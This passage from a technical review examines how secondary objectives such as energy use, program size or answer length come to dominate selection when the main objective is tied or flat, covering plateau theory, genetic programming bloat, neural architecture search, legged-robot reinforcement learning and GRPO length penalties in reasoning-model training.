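| plateau₁ and the number of ones | O(n² log n) on average |
| plateau₁ and the number of zeros | exponential in n, almost always |

Rewarding ones makes every longer block an improvement, so the search moves steadily towards the goal. If zeros are rewarded instead, every shorter block is an improvement, and the search moves back to the start of the plateau and stays there. From there, it can reach the string of all ones only by flipping at least a third of the bits in a single mutation, which for n = 100 has a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁷ per attempt. Without constant factors, the other two entries are 1,000,000 and about 46,000.

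Brockhoff and colleagues trace these results to two effects of adding an objective. It can break ties, turning a plateau into a slope, or make previously ranked candidates incomparable, turning a slope into a plateau. Either effect may help or harm. In another proof, they combine plateau₁ with its mirror image, whose goal is the all-zeros string. Optimising either alone takes Θ(n³) time, but optimising both together takes O(n² log n), because each provides a slope where the other is flat.

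The 2009 journal version, *On the effects of adding objectives to plateau functions*, adds experiments in which the same behaviour appears in problems that already have more than one objective. Splitting an existing objective into parts, by contrast, can only create plateaus of incomparable candidates, according to *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions*. If two robots tie on a total, one can score higher on one part only by scoring lower on another, so splitting the total can't favour either of them.

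If ones represent muscle and the string of all ones represents a robot that can walk, minimising energy corresponds to rewarding zeros. The comparison holds only if walking takes more muscle than the failing robots have. If it takes less, an energy objective could speed up the search. The plateau is also much simpler than a space of robot bodies, because it is a single line of strings, each one bit flip from the next. The theorem proves that a harmless-looking second objective can block a search completely, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

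Later work on such helper objectives mostly assumes that some of them lead towards the main goal. *Unlearning Works Better Than You Think* (Bendahi, Fradin and Lerasle, 2025) studies a function that gives zero both to strings with very few ones and to strings that are close to the goal but have not reached it. The parameter ℓ sets the width of these two flat regions. One helper objective rewards ones in the first region, and another does so in the second. A learning rule picks which objective to use and penalises moves that leave its value unchanged, so the search soon drops a helper that has stopped helping. The method needs Θ(n²/ℓ² + n log n) steps, compared with an earlier bound of O(n² log n/ℓ) for a similar method. Its helpers were designed to guide the search across the flat regions, which gives them a large advantage over an energy objective added for other reasons.

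Helpers that conflict with the main objective are riskier. In *Runtime Analysis of Different Approaches to Select Conflicting Auxiliary Objectives*, Buzdalova, Petrova and Buzdalov study a search for a target string containing both ones and zeros, with one helper that rewards ones and another that rewards zeros. A method that picks one objective at a time can get stuck forever. In their example, it gains a correct bit while rewarding ones, learns to prefer that helper and reaches the string of all ones. It then rejects every change, because any change would reduce the number of ones. A method that always includes the main objective in the comparison needs only O(n log n) steps. That guarantee depends on the main objective rewarding each correct bit, which it can't do when every candidate has the minimum score.

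A search can also cross a plateau by using the differences among tied candidates. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) analyses a plateau from which the search must change k further bits correctly to reach the goal. If k is constant, a population of order log n can escape in O(n) expected iterations with crossover and suitable parent selection. Crossover can only recombine differences that the parents still have, so a secondary objective that makes the failing candidates alike would leave fewer differences to recombine, though the paper does not test this.

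### Conditions for the shift

Selection turns to the remaining objectives only when the main objective offers little variation it can use. Exact ties are the clearest case, but small differences may also be useless if they come from noise or don't lead to further improvement. How much small differences count depends on the selection rule. In the weighted sum with k = 20, sprawling 0.01 metres is worth 0.2 points, the same as reducing the share of active voxels by 0.2 percentage points, and energy would still dominate the ranking. Under Pareto dominance, the same 0.01 metres put a robot on the first front.

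Failing candidates must also differ on the secondary objective, and their offspring must inherit some of the difference. If all four motionless robots had 30% of their voxels active, selection could not favour any of them on energy until mutation produced some variety. Inheritance matters because selection acts on parents. In the example, selection lowered the parents' average actuation by 7.1 points. If offspring inherited half of that change, their average would fall by about 3.6 points, and if their muscle were unrelated to their parents', it would not fall at all.

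Finally, the selection rule has to use the secondary objective to compare candidates that fail the main one. Weighted sums and ordinary Pareto dominance both do this. Cheney and colleagues' score multiplied distance by a penalty factor, so if every distance is exactly zero, every score is zero and the penalty has no effect.

Some rules use a second objective without rewarding low values of it. Chuan, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Specializing Meta Multi-Objectivization as Baseline for Software Engineering Optimization*, warn that ordinary Pareto selection may spend its budget on candidates that are good on a helper objective and poor on the target. They study a method that instead minimises two combinations of the target t and the helper a:

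g₁ = t + a and g₂ = t − a

If two candidates tie on t, the one with the lower a is better on g₁ and worse on g₂, so neither dominates. All four motionless robots would therefore share the first front, with no preference for the idle one. The method comes from earlier work on tuning software configurations and is meant to help a search escape local optima. Chuan and colleagues tested it on nine kinds of software problem, but not specifically on populations in which every candidate fails.

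The S1 runs on land probably met all of these conditions. The robots barely differed in distance, the genotype determined which voxels were active, and the search counted energy for every robot, including those that could not walk.

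## Experiments with program size and network size as the second objective

Every S1 run used the same three objectives, so the soft-robot data cannot distinguish selection for low energy from chance. Genetic programming researchers have come closer to a controlled test, using program size instead of energy use. They switched parts of the search on and off and measured how far the programs shrank.

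These programs are trees, and a tree's size is its number of components, or nodes. The smallest tree is a single node, such as one input variable returned unchanged. Minimising size limits bloat. A depth limit would too, but designers rarely know in advance what depth a problem needs, as Badran and Rockett (2010) point out in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*.

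Liu and colleagues call accuracy and size an imbalanced pair. Deleting components at random makes a tree smaller, but making it more accurate requires the right components in the right order.

The 6-parity problem, a common test in this field, shows how large the imbalance can be. A tree receives six bits and must work out whether the number of ones is odd. Its error is the number of wrong answers over all 64 possible inputs. A tree that ignores any bit gets 32 wrong, because flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the tree's answer. If every operation takes two inputs, a tree needs at least 11 nodes (six inputs and five operations) to use all six bits. All smaller trees therefore tie at 32 errors, and a single-node tree dominates those with more than one node. Yet an 11-node tree can solve the problem if XOR, which checks whether two bits differ, is available.

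### Population collapse

In *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001) selected for small size and diversity as well as fitness. They found that the search converged too early without the diversity objective, according to a review of the field by Burlacu, Kronberger and colleagues (2019) in *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*.

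De Jong and Pollack examined this failure in *Multi-objective Methods for Tree Size Control* (2003). With crossover alone, their population soon consisted entirely of single-node trees. The population did not collapse when they added mutation and a mechanism for keeping it diverse, nor in a third series of experiments with a second diversity mechanism. They concluded that selecting for small size requires explicitly maintaining diversity.

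Badran and Rockett had minimised size for years without any such mechanism and had not seen a collapse, but a reviewer of one of their papers told them the approach does not work. They noticed that de Jong and Pollack had introduced mutation and diversity maintenance together, so the experiments could not show which had prevented the collapse.

Badran and Rockett therefore tested mutation alone. They evolved populations of 100 trees on 6-parity and on four standard classification data sets (liver disorders, diabetes, breast cancer and glass types). In the basic version, the 34 best-ranked trees survived each generation unchanged, and 66 offspring replaced the rest.

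Across many tens of runs without mutation, the population always collapsed to single-node trees. The collapse took about 10 generations with a type of crossover that favours branches near the root. When every offspring also underwent mutation, the population never collapsed under any of the eight combinations of two crossover methods, two mutation methods and two ways of replacing the population.

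Crossover creates a single-node tree whenever it replaces the root of one parent with a leaf from the other. These trees rank highly because no tree is smaller, so they often become parents. Two single-node parents can only produce single-node trees, so crossover cannot make larger trees once every tree in the population has one node.

Copies also accumulate because two identical trees have equal scores, so neither dominates the other and both stay on the first front. Burlacu and colleagues warn that standard NSGA-II can fill its front with single-node trees in this way. In their version, a tree dominates its duplicates, and the program rounds errors to a fixed number of decimal places so that negligible differences don't keep extra trees on the front.

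### What mutation does at the root

Mutation in these experiments replaced a randomly chosen branch with a new random one. Badran and Rockett allowed it only at the root in one experiment, and everywhere except the root in another. Mutating only the root prevented the collapse, but mutating everywhere else did not.

A single-node tree has only a root, so mutation replaces the whole tree with a larger one. If every offspring undergoes mutation, no new single-node tree survives to become a parent. If the mutation probability is 0.75, about a quarter of them are left unmutated. Badran and Rockett found partial collapse at probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with fewer single-node trees as the probability rose. Even when they mutated every offspring, single-node trees made up as much as 10% of the population, because a few from the first generation survived as elites.

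Banning the smallest trees did not have the same effect. Badran and Rockett turned mutation off and rejected any offspring below a minimum depth, repeating crossover until a tree was deep enough. The population then collapsed to exactly that depth, so with a minimum of five levels, every tree in the final population had five. A ban removes the most extreme candidates, but selection still favours extremes, so the most extreme candidates still allowed take over. This supports the earlier inference about S1 that a minimum body size would only move the search to the smallest body the software accepts.

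Badran and Rockett also tried SPEA2, an algorithm that keeps non-dominated candidates in an archive and, once the archive is full, removes those closest to one another. Without mutation, about half of the 100-place archive consisted of single-node trees, and it typically held only about five different trees. SPEA2 starts protecting diversity only when the archive is full, and by then little remained. Their earlier paper, *The roles of diversity preservation and mutation in preventing population collapse* (2007), had found that a different diversity mechanism, which compares genotypes, was also ineffective.

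That paper also concluded that mutation must enlarge trees on average to balance the shrinkage caused by selection. In the 2010 experiments, this balance depended heavily on the size of the inserted branches. The table gives average tree sizes for runs on the liver data with crossover and mutation methods that favour branches near the root.

| Levels in each inserted branch | Average nodes per tree if all offspring enter the population | Average nodes per tree if only well-ranked offspring enter |
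|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 66.7 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 411.6 | 14.3 |

An average of 3.2 nodes means that a typical tree applied one operation to two inputs. Badran and Rockett did not count this as collapse, because they were concerned only with a complete loss of diversity. They found no significant differences in error on new data between any of their configurations, so the small average size did no measurable harm here. But each configuration had only ten runs, so they could have missed moderate differences.

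### Evolvability degeneration

Liu and colleagues used mutation and still found that small models came to make up much of the population. They ran NSGA-II 30 times with a population of 500 on Airfoil, a data set of noise measurements from wing sections. Crossover produced 90% of the offspring and mutation 10%. Single-node models soon spread and never fell below about 30% of the population. Slightly larger models appeared later, but models with more than 20 nodes rarely appeared.

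These populations never collapsed completely, so the researchers called the problem evolvability degeneration instead. They define evolvability as the chance that a model's offspring will be relatively accurate. They hypothesised that small models hold back the search because they have low evolvability.

NSGA-II produced too few large models to test this, so Liu and colleagues evolved some separately. They ran 100 searches for accuracy alone, with various size limits, and kept the best models of each size. They then set a threshold at the 90th percentile of accuracy of all the collected models. For each size, they picked a random model 100 times, mutated it and counted how often the offspring beat the threshold. They did the same with crossover for every pair of sizes.

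Larger models produced accurate offspring more often under mutation. Under crossover, the parent that supplied most of the offspring had to be large, while the size of the parent that donated a branch hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues saw the same general trend when they compared offspring with their own parents, which matters because large models may be more accurate to begin with, so their offspring would start closer to the threshold. They also saw the trend on a second data set. However, they scaled the frequencies between the lowest and the highest, so the published results show which sizes make better parents but not how rare success is.

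Their remedy, evoNSGA-II, limits how many models of each size can survive. In every generation, it calculates, for each parent size, the share of offspring that beat the population's median accuracy. It then scales these success rates to add up to the population size and uses them as caps. In a population of 100, success rates of 5% for single-node parents, 15% for 5-node parents and 30% for 15-node parents would give caps of 10, 30 and 60. If the caps leave places empty, the algorithm resets its counts and goes through the fronts again, so a size can exceed its cap.

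Liu and colleagues compared evoNSGA-II with seven other algorithms on ten data sets, with 30 runs each. They measured hypervolume, the area of error and size combinations that the best models dominate, where larger is better and the maximum was 1.21. evoNSGA-II beat NSGA-II on all ten data sets on the training data, and on new data it won on nine and tied on the other. Across the 70 training-data comparisons with all seven algorithms, evoNSGA-II was significantly better in 64, worse in one and no different in five.

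The method that came closest to evoNSGA-II was a much simpler variant of NSGA-II that gives duplicates the worst rank. On the Airfoil training data, NSGA-II scored 0.652, the simple variant 0.780 and evoNSGA-II 0.799, so ranking duplicates last achieved about 87% of evoNSGA-II's improvement over NSGA-II. Much of NSGA-II's shortfall on Airfoil therefore seems to have come from duplicates. With a population of 5,000, evoNSGA-II beat the simple variant on six training sets and tied on four, but the two did not differ significantly on new data.

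*Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) still uses the simple remedy of penalising duplicates to stop NSGA-II from making too many copies of small expressions. Its second objective is the number of different variables in a model, which tends to fall as the model gets smaller.

### Whether the two results conflict

Liu and colleagues present their finding as a correction to the claim that mutation is enough to prevent collapse, but Badran and Rockett's results would lead us to expect a large share of single-node models in these runs. Badran and Rockett prevented collapse by mutating every offspring, and they also found large numbers of single-node trees at lower mutation rates. In Liu and colleagues' runs, about 90% of offspring came from crossover and were not mutated.

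The papers also use different standards. A population averaging 3.2 nodes per tree passes Badran and Rockett's test because it still varies and mutation keeps adding new material. The same population might well fail Liu and colleagues' test, which was whether the search found larger and more accurate models at a reasonable rate.

So the results are probably different degrees of one effect, ranging from a slow search to complete collapse. But the experiments differed in more than mutation rate. Liu and colleagues used NSGA-II, larger populations and different data, and they predicted numbers, while Badran and Rockett classified cases. Neither team ran a direct test, which would vary the mutation rate in small steps within NSGA-II and track both the number of single-node trees and the rate of improvement.

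### Rewarding unusual sizes

Another remedy replaces size as the second objective. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Size Diversity for Symbolic Regression Problem*, score each tree by how crowded its size is:

size diversity(s) = [N(s − l) + … + N(s) + … + N(s + l)] ÷ (2l + 1)

N(s) is the number of trees with s nodes, and l is the number of neighbouring sizes included on each side. A lower score is better. With l = 1, if 90 trees have one node and none have two, each of the 90 scores 30. A tree alone at 24 nodes, with none at 23 or 25, scores about 0.33, so small trees lose their advantage as soon as they become common.

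Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven data sets, using 30 runs of 1,000 generations with populations of 500. They took the most accurate model from each final population. The table gives these models' average error on new data for four of the data sets, with their average number of nodes in brackets. The data were standardised, so a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1.

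| Data set | Accuracy only | NSGA-II minimising size | NSGA-II with size diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.363 (98) | 0.574 (9) | 0.280 (90) |
| Dow chemical | 0.458 (96) | 0.871 (3) | 0.449 (73) |
| Energy: cooling | 0.244 (90) | 0.175 (7) | 0.106 (62) |
| Yacht | 0.107 (95) | 0.347 (6) | 0.052 (76) |

When size was minimised on the Dow chemical data, even the most accurate models had about three nodes and were little better than predicting the average. But minimising size isn't always harmful. On the cooling data, the seven-node models were more accurate than the models thirteen times as large that the search for accuracy alone produced, and the same was true on a related heating data set.

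Size diversity gave the lowest error on all four data sets in the table. However, its models had 62 to 90 nodes, close to the limit of 100, so it lost most of the compactness the size objective was meant to provide. Zhang and colleagues excluded runs with an error above 1 as outliers, so their averages leave out the worst failures. They do not report how many runs they excluded.

How the search represents its models may matter as much as the second objective. *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) restricts every model to a ratio of two functions, each a linear regression on transformed variables. With this restriction, using NSGA-II to minimise error and size improved results on some benchmarks and left the rest about the same as with a single objective, possibly because regression fits the coefficients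 directly, so even a short expression can be accurate.

### The small model trap

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. It usually looks for networks that are accurate but have few parameters or need little computation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *CARS* that an evolutionary search of this kind discarded large networks too early, a problem they called the small model trap.

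To save time, CARS trains one large network and treats each candidate as a part of it, so candidates share parameters. Because training and selection alternate, the search must compare candidates before they are fully trained. Their parameter counts are exact from the start, but their early accuracy predicts final accuracy poorly.

Yang and colleagues illustrated the problem with three networks trained to recognise images. After 600 passes through the training data, the networks with 2.1, 2.9 and 3.6 million parameters reached accuracies of 96.87%, 97.17% and 97.20%. During the first 50 passes, however, the largest was consistently the least accurate, so both smaller networks dominated it. A search that selected at that stage would have removed the network that later became the most accurate. The middle network was about as accurate as the smallest early on, so random fluctuations could have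 eliminated it too.

With NSGA-III, only small networks remained after 20 generations, and the search ended with networks of about 2.4 million parameters. Yang and colleagues then added a second ranking, based on the number of parameters and how fast accuracy was improving, and merged its fronts with those of the usual ranking. This kept large, slow-learning networks in the population, and the final networks had between 2.4 and 3.6 million parameters. The smallest had an error of 3.00% and the largest 2.62%.

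All of these networks worked, so the trap reduced accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. As with S1, though, the secondary objective determined which candidates survived because the main one provided too little reliable information.

Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling*, trace part of the bias to a different cause. Many genotypes encode medium-sized networks, but few encode very small or very large ones, so a random first generation contains mostly small and medium networks before selection begins. They add that non-dominated sorting alone does not maintain enough diversity afterwards.

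Xue and colleagues instead choose the first generation so that its networks are spread evenly by how much computation they need. They then evolve medium-sized networks in one population and small and large ones in another, exchanging candidates every generation. Their tests with each component removed indicate that both the even starting spread and the separate populations improve diversity and performance. A shortage of large candidates therefore does not show that selection removed them, because the encoding may have made them rare from the start.

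### Rare improvement and no improvement

In most of these experiments, some candidates do better than others on the main objective, and further improvement is rare but possible. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models take over because they multiply faster than the search finds better large ones. For example, if the number of single-node trees in a population of 500 doubled every generation, they could fill the population in about 9 generations. If one offspring in 10,000 were a better large tree, the first would take 20 generations to appear on average. When a better tree appears, it joins the first front and NSGA-II protects it, which may be why Liu and colleagues' populations slowly recovered.

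At the floor, that wait could last for the whole run, as it did for S1 on land.

The nearest equivalent in program evolution is a collapsed 6-parity population, in which every tree makes 32 errors. Half of the initial trees were seven levels deep, large enough to use all six bits, but crossover and selection removed them. The S1 runs reached the floor without such a collapse because the material was too soft for walking.

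The soft-robot search also used mutation without crossover. In Badran and Rockett's experiments, crossover between single-node trees made the collapse permanent, and mutation prevented it. The balance between selection and mutation described earlier is therefore more likely than all S1 robots becoming identical.

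## The same effect in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also improves behaviour by trial and error, but it usually trains a single controller, called a policy, instead of breeding a population. Training scores the policy's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Designers often make the reward a weighted sum by subtracting a penalty for energy use, or for long answers if the policy is a language model. Several teams have varied only the weight of the penalty, a comparison that the soft-robot study lacked.

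### Legged robots that stand still

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, on rough ground. Its reward was forward speed in metres per second minus α times motor power in watts. They trained four policies with each of four values of α.

| α | Average speed (m/s) | Average power (W) |
|---|---|---|
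| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 1,656 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 1,557 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 775 |
| 0.003 | 0.00 | 55 |

At the three lower weights, the robots reached the end of the course before time ran out. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.001 halved their power use without slowing them. Tripling α again produced robots that did not walk, and these had the lowest power use in the table.

With α at 0.003, standing still scores −0.16, which beats the −1.08 that the 775-watt gait would score. But a slower gait would have beaten both. In a related experiment, Bohez and colleagues trained the robot to minimise power while keeping to a minimum speed of 0.5 metres per second, and it moved at about 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts. With the same α, that gait would score 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12. So the motionless policies were probably stuck at a local optimum, a behaviour that scores better than any similar behaviour but worse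 than a very different one.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) gives the same explanation for why ANYmal, a dog-sized robot, stood still when the penalties on joint torque and speed were high. The remedy was to multiply the penalties by a factor that rises from 0.3 towards 1, so that the robot learns to move before they reach full strength. Standing still can also be temporary. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), the robot first learned to stand, around epoch 500 of training, and then began to walk, using slightly more energy.

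Dividing energy by distance does not reliably solve the problem. In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) rewarded a simulated robot for matching a commanded speed and for using little energy per metre. The robot walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones when the energy weight was 1.0, but with a weight of 1.5 it stopped whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second. The paper's plot of energy per metre omits those speeds, where the value is undefined because the robot covers no distance.

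An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, found another way to avoid the penalty for walking. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021) used it to train a policy under a large energy penalty. Most rewards were negative, so the policy learned to end each episode early, which limited the total penalty. The researchers had to cut the energy weight to a tenth to keep the reward positive. A different kind of policy, trained with the lower weight and a bonus for staying alive, learned only to stand.

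A strong energy penalty can also work well. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), moderate weights of 3 to 4 cut power use by more than 30% and made the robot's speed slightly less accurate, but training failed at weights above 10. In *LoComposition* (2026), Kordos, Franz and colleagues raised the weight gradually over 12,000 training iterations. Their robot used 76% less energy per metre than one trained without the penalty, but the terrain it could handle was somewhat easier. A version that could not sense the terrain ahead walked too little for them to calculate energy per metre. The penalty may not have caused this, because they did not train a version without both the penalty and terrain sensing for comparison.

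All of these robots were physically able to walk, unlike the S1 robots on land, and their speeds were not tied. The penalty outweighed the reward for speed before the policy had learned a gait that was worth the energy. Exact ties are more common when training language models, where an answer is often scored only as right or wrong.

### Groups of wrong answers

Developers train many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, gives the formula:

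Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ (s + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in a group of four is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

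A length penalty changes this. Suppose two answers are both wrong, with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ is the shorter, and each earns −β times its length:

- The average reward is −β(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2.
- The shorter answer's reward is β(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/2 above the average, and the longer one's is the same amount below it.
- The standard deviation is also β(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/2.

If we ignore δ, the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. Both β and the difference in length cancel, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. (This uses the population standard deviation; the sample version gives about ±0.71, which doesn't depend on β either.) For the motionless robots, the weight on distance dropped out of the covariance. Here the weight on the secondary objective drops out too, because GRPO rescales whatever differences remain.

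In practice, δ weakens the signal when the rewards are very close. Suppose δ is 0.0001, β is 0.01, and the program measures length as a fraction of an 8,192-token limit (a token is a word or part of one). A difference of 1,000 tokens then gives advantages of ±0.86, but a difference of one token gives only ±0.006.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Any length term added to the reward enters the advantage, even if the task reward barely separates the answers. In their experiments, additive length penalties reduced task reward at every weight they tried. They also tested the penalty from the Kimi k1.5 model, which penalises longer answers whether they are correct or wrong, and report that training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to penalising wrong answers, but do not give results for that run.

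All-wrong groups are common only for questions the model rarely solves. If it solves a question 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 will be all wrong. At 20% this falls to 2.8%, and at 70% it is practically zero. However, the same network answers every question, so if it learns to give short answers to the hardest questions, it could start giving them to questions it can solve.

### A penalty on the length of wrong answers

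Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied whether penalising the length of wrong answers makes training collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16 answers. In the runs below, a correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and the weight of the length penalty on wrong answers, β, varied. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The untrained model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

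| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.8% (2,778) | 87.8% (2,879) | 88.0% (3,366) | 86.8% (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0% (3,937) | 80.6% (1,634) | 76.0% (1,598) | 83.8% (1,823) | 87.6% (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0% (2,977) | 67.8% (970) | 65.4% (1,005) | 62.8% (832) | 82.8% (1,812) |
| 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 59.6% (591) | 65.8% (901) | 61.8% (991) | 66.2% (1,453) |

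All three runs that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed, including the one with β at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the penalty is a structural cause of collapse, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient for stable training.

The runs in the table are weak evidence for this. One of the two runs without a penalty also collapsed, and it ended with the lowest accuracy. Each positive value of β had only one run. If the penalty had no effect and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, there would still be a 40% chance that the surviving run was one of the two without a penalty. Of the four runs that collapsed, the one with the largest penalty collapsed last.

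In a broader comparison in the same paper, all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the six others. This looks like stronger evidence, but the methods also differ in other ways. One of the eight must be GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method whose accuracy fell to 55.8%. The formula the paper prints for it gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, so its collapse cannot count as evidence against length penalties on wrong answers.

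The bonus for short correct answers may matter at least as much. If all 16 answers are correct, only the bonus separates them, and its weight cancels in the same way as β. Such groups are common for easy questions. A model that solves a question 95% of the time will get all 16 answers right in 44% of its groups. A run that rewarded only accuracy still scored 88.8% after 1,000 steps, using 4,091 tokens. Lee and colleagues recognise this second route to collapse and blame it for the failure of the run that had no penalty.

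Li and colleagues provide separate evidence for it. They tested an earlier method that penalises length only in correct answers, and accuracy was still lower than with ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, GRPO scored 87.2%, while this method scored 76.0% with a weight of 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2.

### Two problems with the explanation

The reward formula printed by Lee and colleagues does not match their argument. For a wrong answer of length ℓ, it gives

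−β(1 − ℓ/L)

where L is the token limit of 8,192. With β at 0.10, a wrong answer of 800 tokens earns about −0.090 and one of 8,000 tokens about −0.002. So this formula penalises short wrong answers most, while their theoretical analysis uses −βℓ, which penalises long ones.

The printed formula may be a mistake, and the code may penalise long answers as the text describes. But if the code followed the formula, the penalty favoured longer wrong answers, and the collapse must have had another cause, most likely the bonus for short correct answers. The run with β at 0.10 would fit this reading, since its answers stayed the longest among the runs that collapsed, but one run is not enough to confirm it. Another tested method, GRPO+LP, clearly does penalise long wrong answers. It subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from the reward for every answer, and it fell to 68.0% with 561 tokens. However, it penalises correct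 answers equally, so its result doesn't show whether the drop came from the penalty on wrong answers or the penalty on correct ones.

Even the runs with β = 0 put some length pressure on wrong answers. Every run also gave 1 point for correct formatting, which required a marked final answer, so a response that hit the token limit before marking one would lose the point.

The second problem is that the paper wrongly claims advantages become infinite when wrong answers have nearly equal lengths. For two answers, it derives an advantage of exactly 1, then says that this diverges as the lengths converge. Its proof reduces the advantage to the difference in length divided by twice the standard deviation of the lengths, and lets the standard deviation shrink to zero. But for two answers the standard deviation is always half the difference, so the ratio stays at 1 until the lengths are equal, when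 both advantages are zero.

Advantages also stay bounded in larger groups. When they are calculated using the population standard deviation, no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, or about 3.9 for a group of 16. An advantage reaches this limit when 15 answers have the same reward and one differs.

Part of the explanation still holds without the divergence. In an all-wrong group, even a very small β produces advantages of ordinary size, so lowering β offers little protection. In a mixed group, β has little effect. If 70% of the answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.46. With β at 0.01, length can then change a wrong answer's advantage by at most about 0.02, while the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by over 2. The formatting point would also far outweigh the length penalty in any all-wrong group where only some answers earned it.

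### The adaptive correct-only reward

Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER, which gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It compares each answer's length with 85% of the recent average for correct answers, so the target shrinks as the model becomes more concise. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but falls by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more.

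With this reward, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than at the start. Accuracy on the hardest level fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from a single training run, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus and no penalty also avoided collapse, so it would take more runs to show that the adjustments prevent collapse.

### The least bad failure and the long correct answer

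GRPO can reinforce a failed answer even without a secondary objective. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens when the reward has several grades. Suppose four failed answers earn −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75. The last answer is 0.75 above it, so GRPO makes that answer more likely even though it is wrong.

Their method, CoRPO, does not let the baseline fall below a threshold for correctness. If the threshold is 0, all four answers get negative advantages, and the last answer's advantage is the least negative. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge solutions to coding and maths problems. Models trained on one subject with CoRPO did better on the other than models trained with GRPO.

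Applying the same threshold to the two wrong answers with a length penalty would make both less likely, especially the longer one. Training would no longer reward the model for a short failure, but it would still favour short failures over long ones. However, if a higher grade reflects real progress, reinforcing the least bad failure can help a model reach its first success, and the threshold would remove that help.

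Length penalties can also have the opposite effect and discourage a correct answer. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct answers and three wrong ones. Without a length penalty, every correct answer has an advantage of 1. A penalty on correct answers lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The average reward is now 0.255, so the longest correct answer falls below it and has an advantage of about −0.18, which means training makes that answer less likely.

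The problem arises because the algorithm compares the long answer with shorter correct ones as well as with wrong ones. DRPO instead compares lengths only among correct answers and uses the result to weight each one. Longer correct answers get smaller weights, but the weights are always positive. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues cut answer length by 77% on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, with a 1.1% loss in performance. The next best method cut length by 68% with a 4.3% loss.

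### Using format errors when every attempt fails

A secondary signal can be useful when every attempt fails, if it leads towards completing the task. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate a computer through its screen, command line and other software tools. Tasks can take more than 100 steps, and early in training, often every attempt fails because the agent makes an invalid tool call. An invalid call ends the attempt at once, with a reward of −1.

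If every attempt at a task ends in an invalid call, the rewards are identical and ordinary GRPO gives no training signal. Wang and colleagues therefore assign each attempt an advantage of −1/√K, where K is the number of attempts. With four attempts, this is −0.5. The update applies only to the step with the error, so it makes the invalid call less likely without discouraging the earlier steps. When rewards are tied for any other reason, the advantage remains zero.

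Unlike a length penalty, this rule does not select a best attempt among the failures. The signal is also useful because it encourages valid tool calls, which an agent needs to finish a task. This resembles rewarding 1s in the plateau problem, where each additional 1 brought the search closer to the goal.

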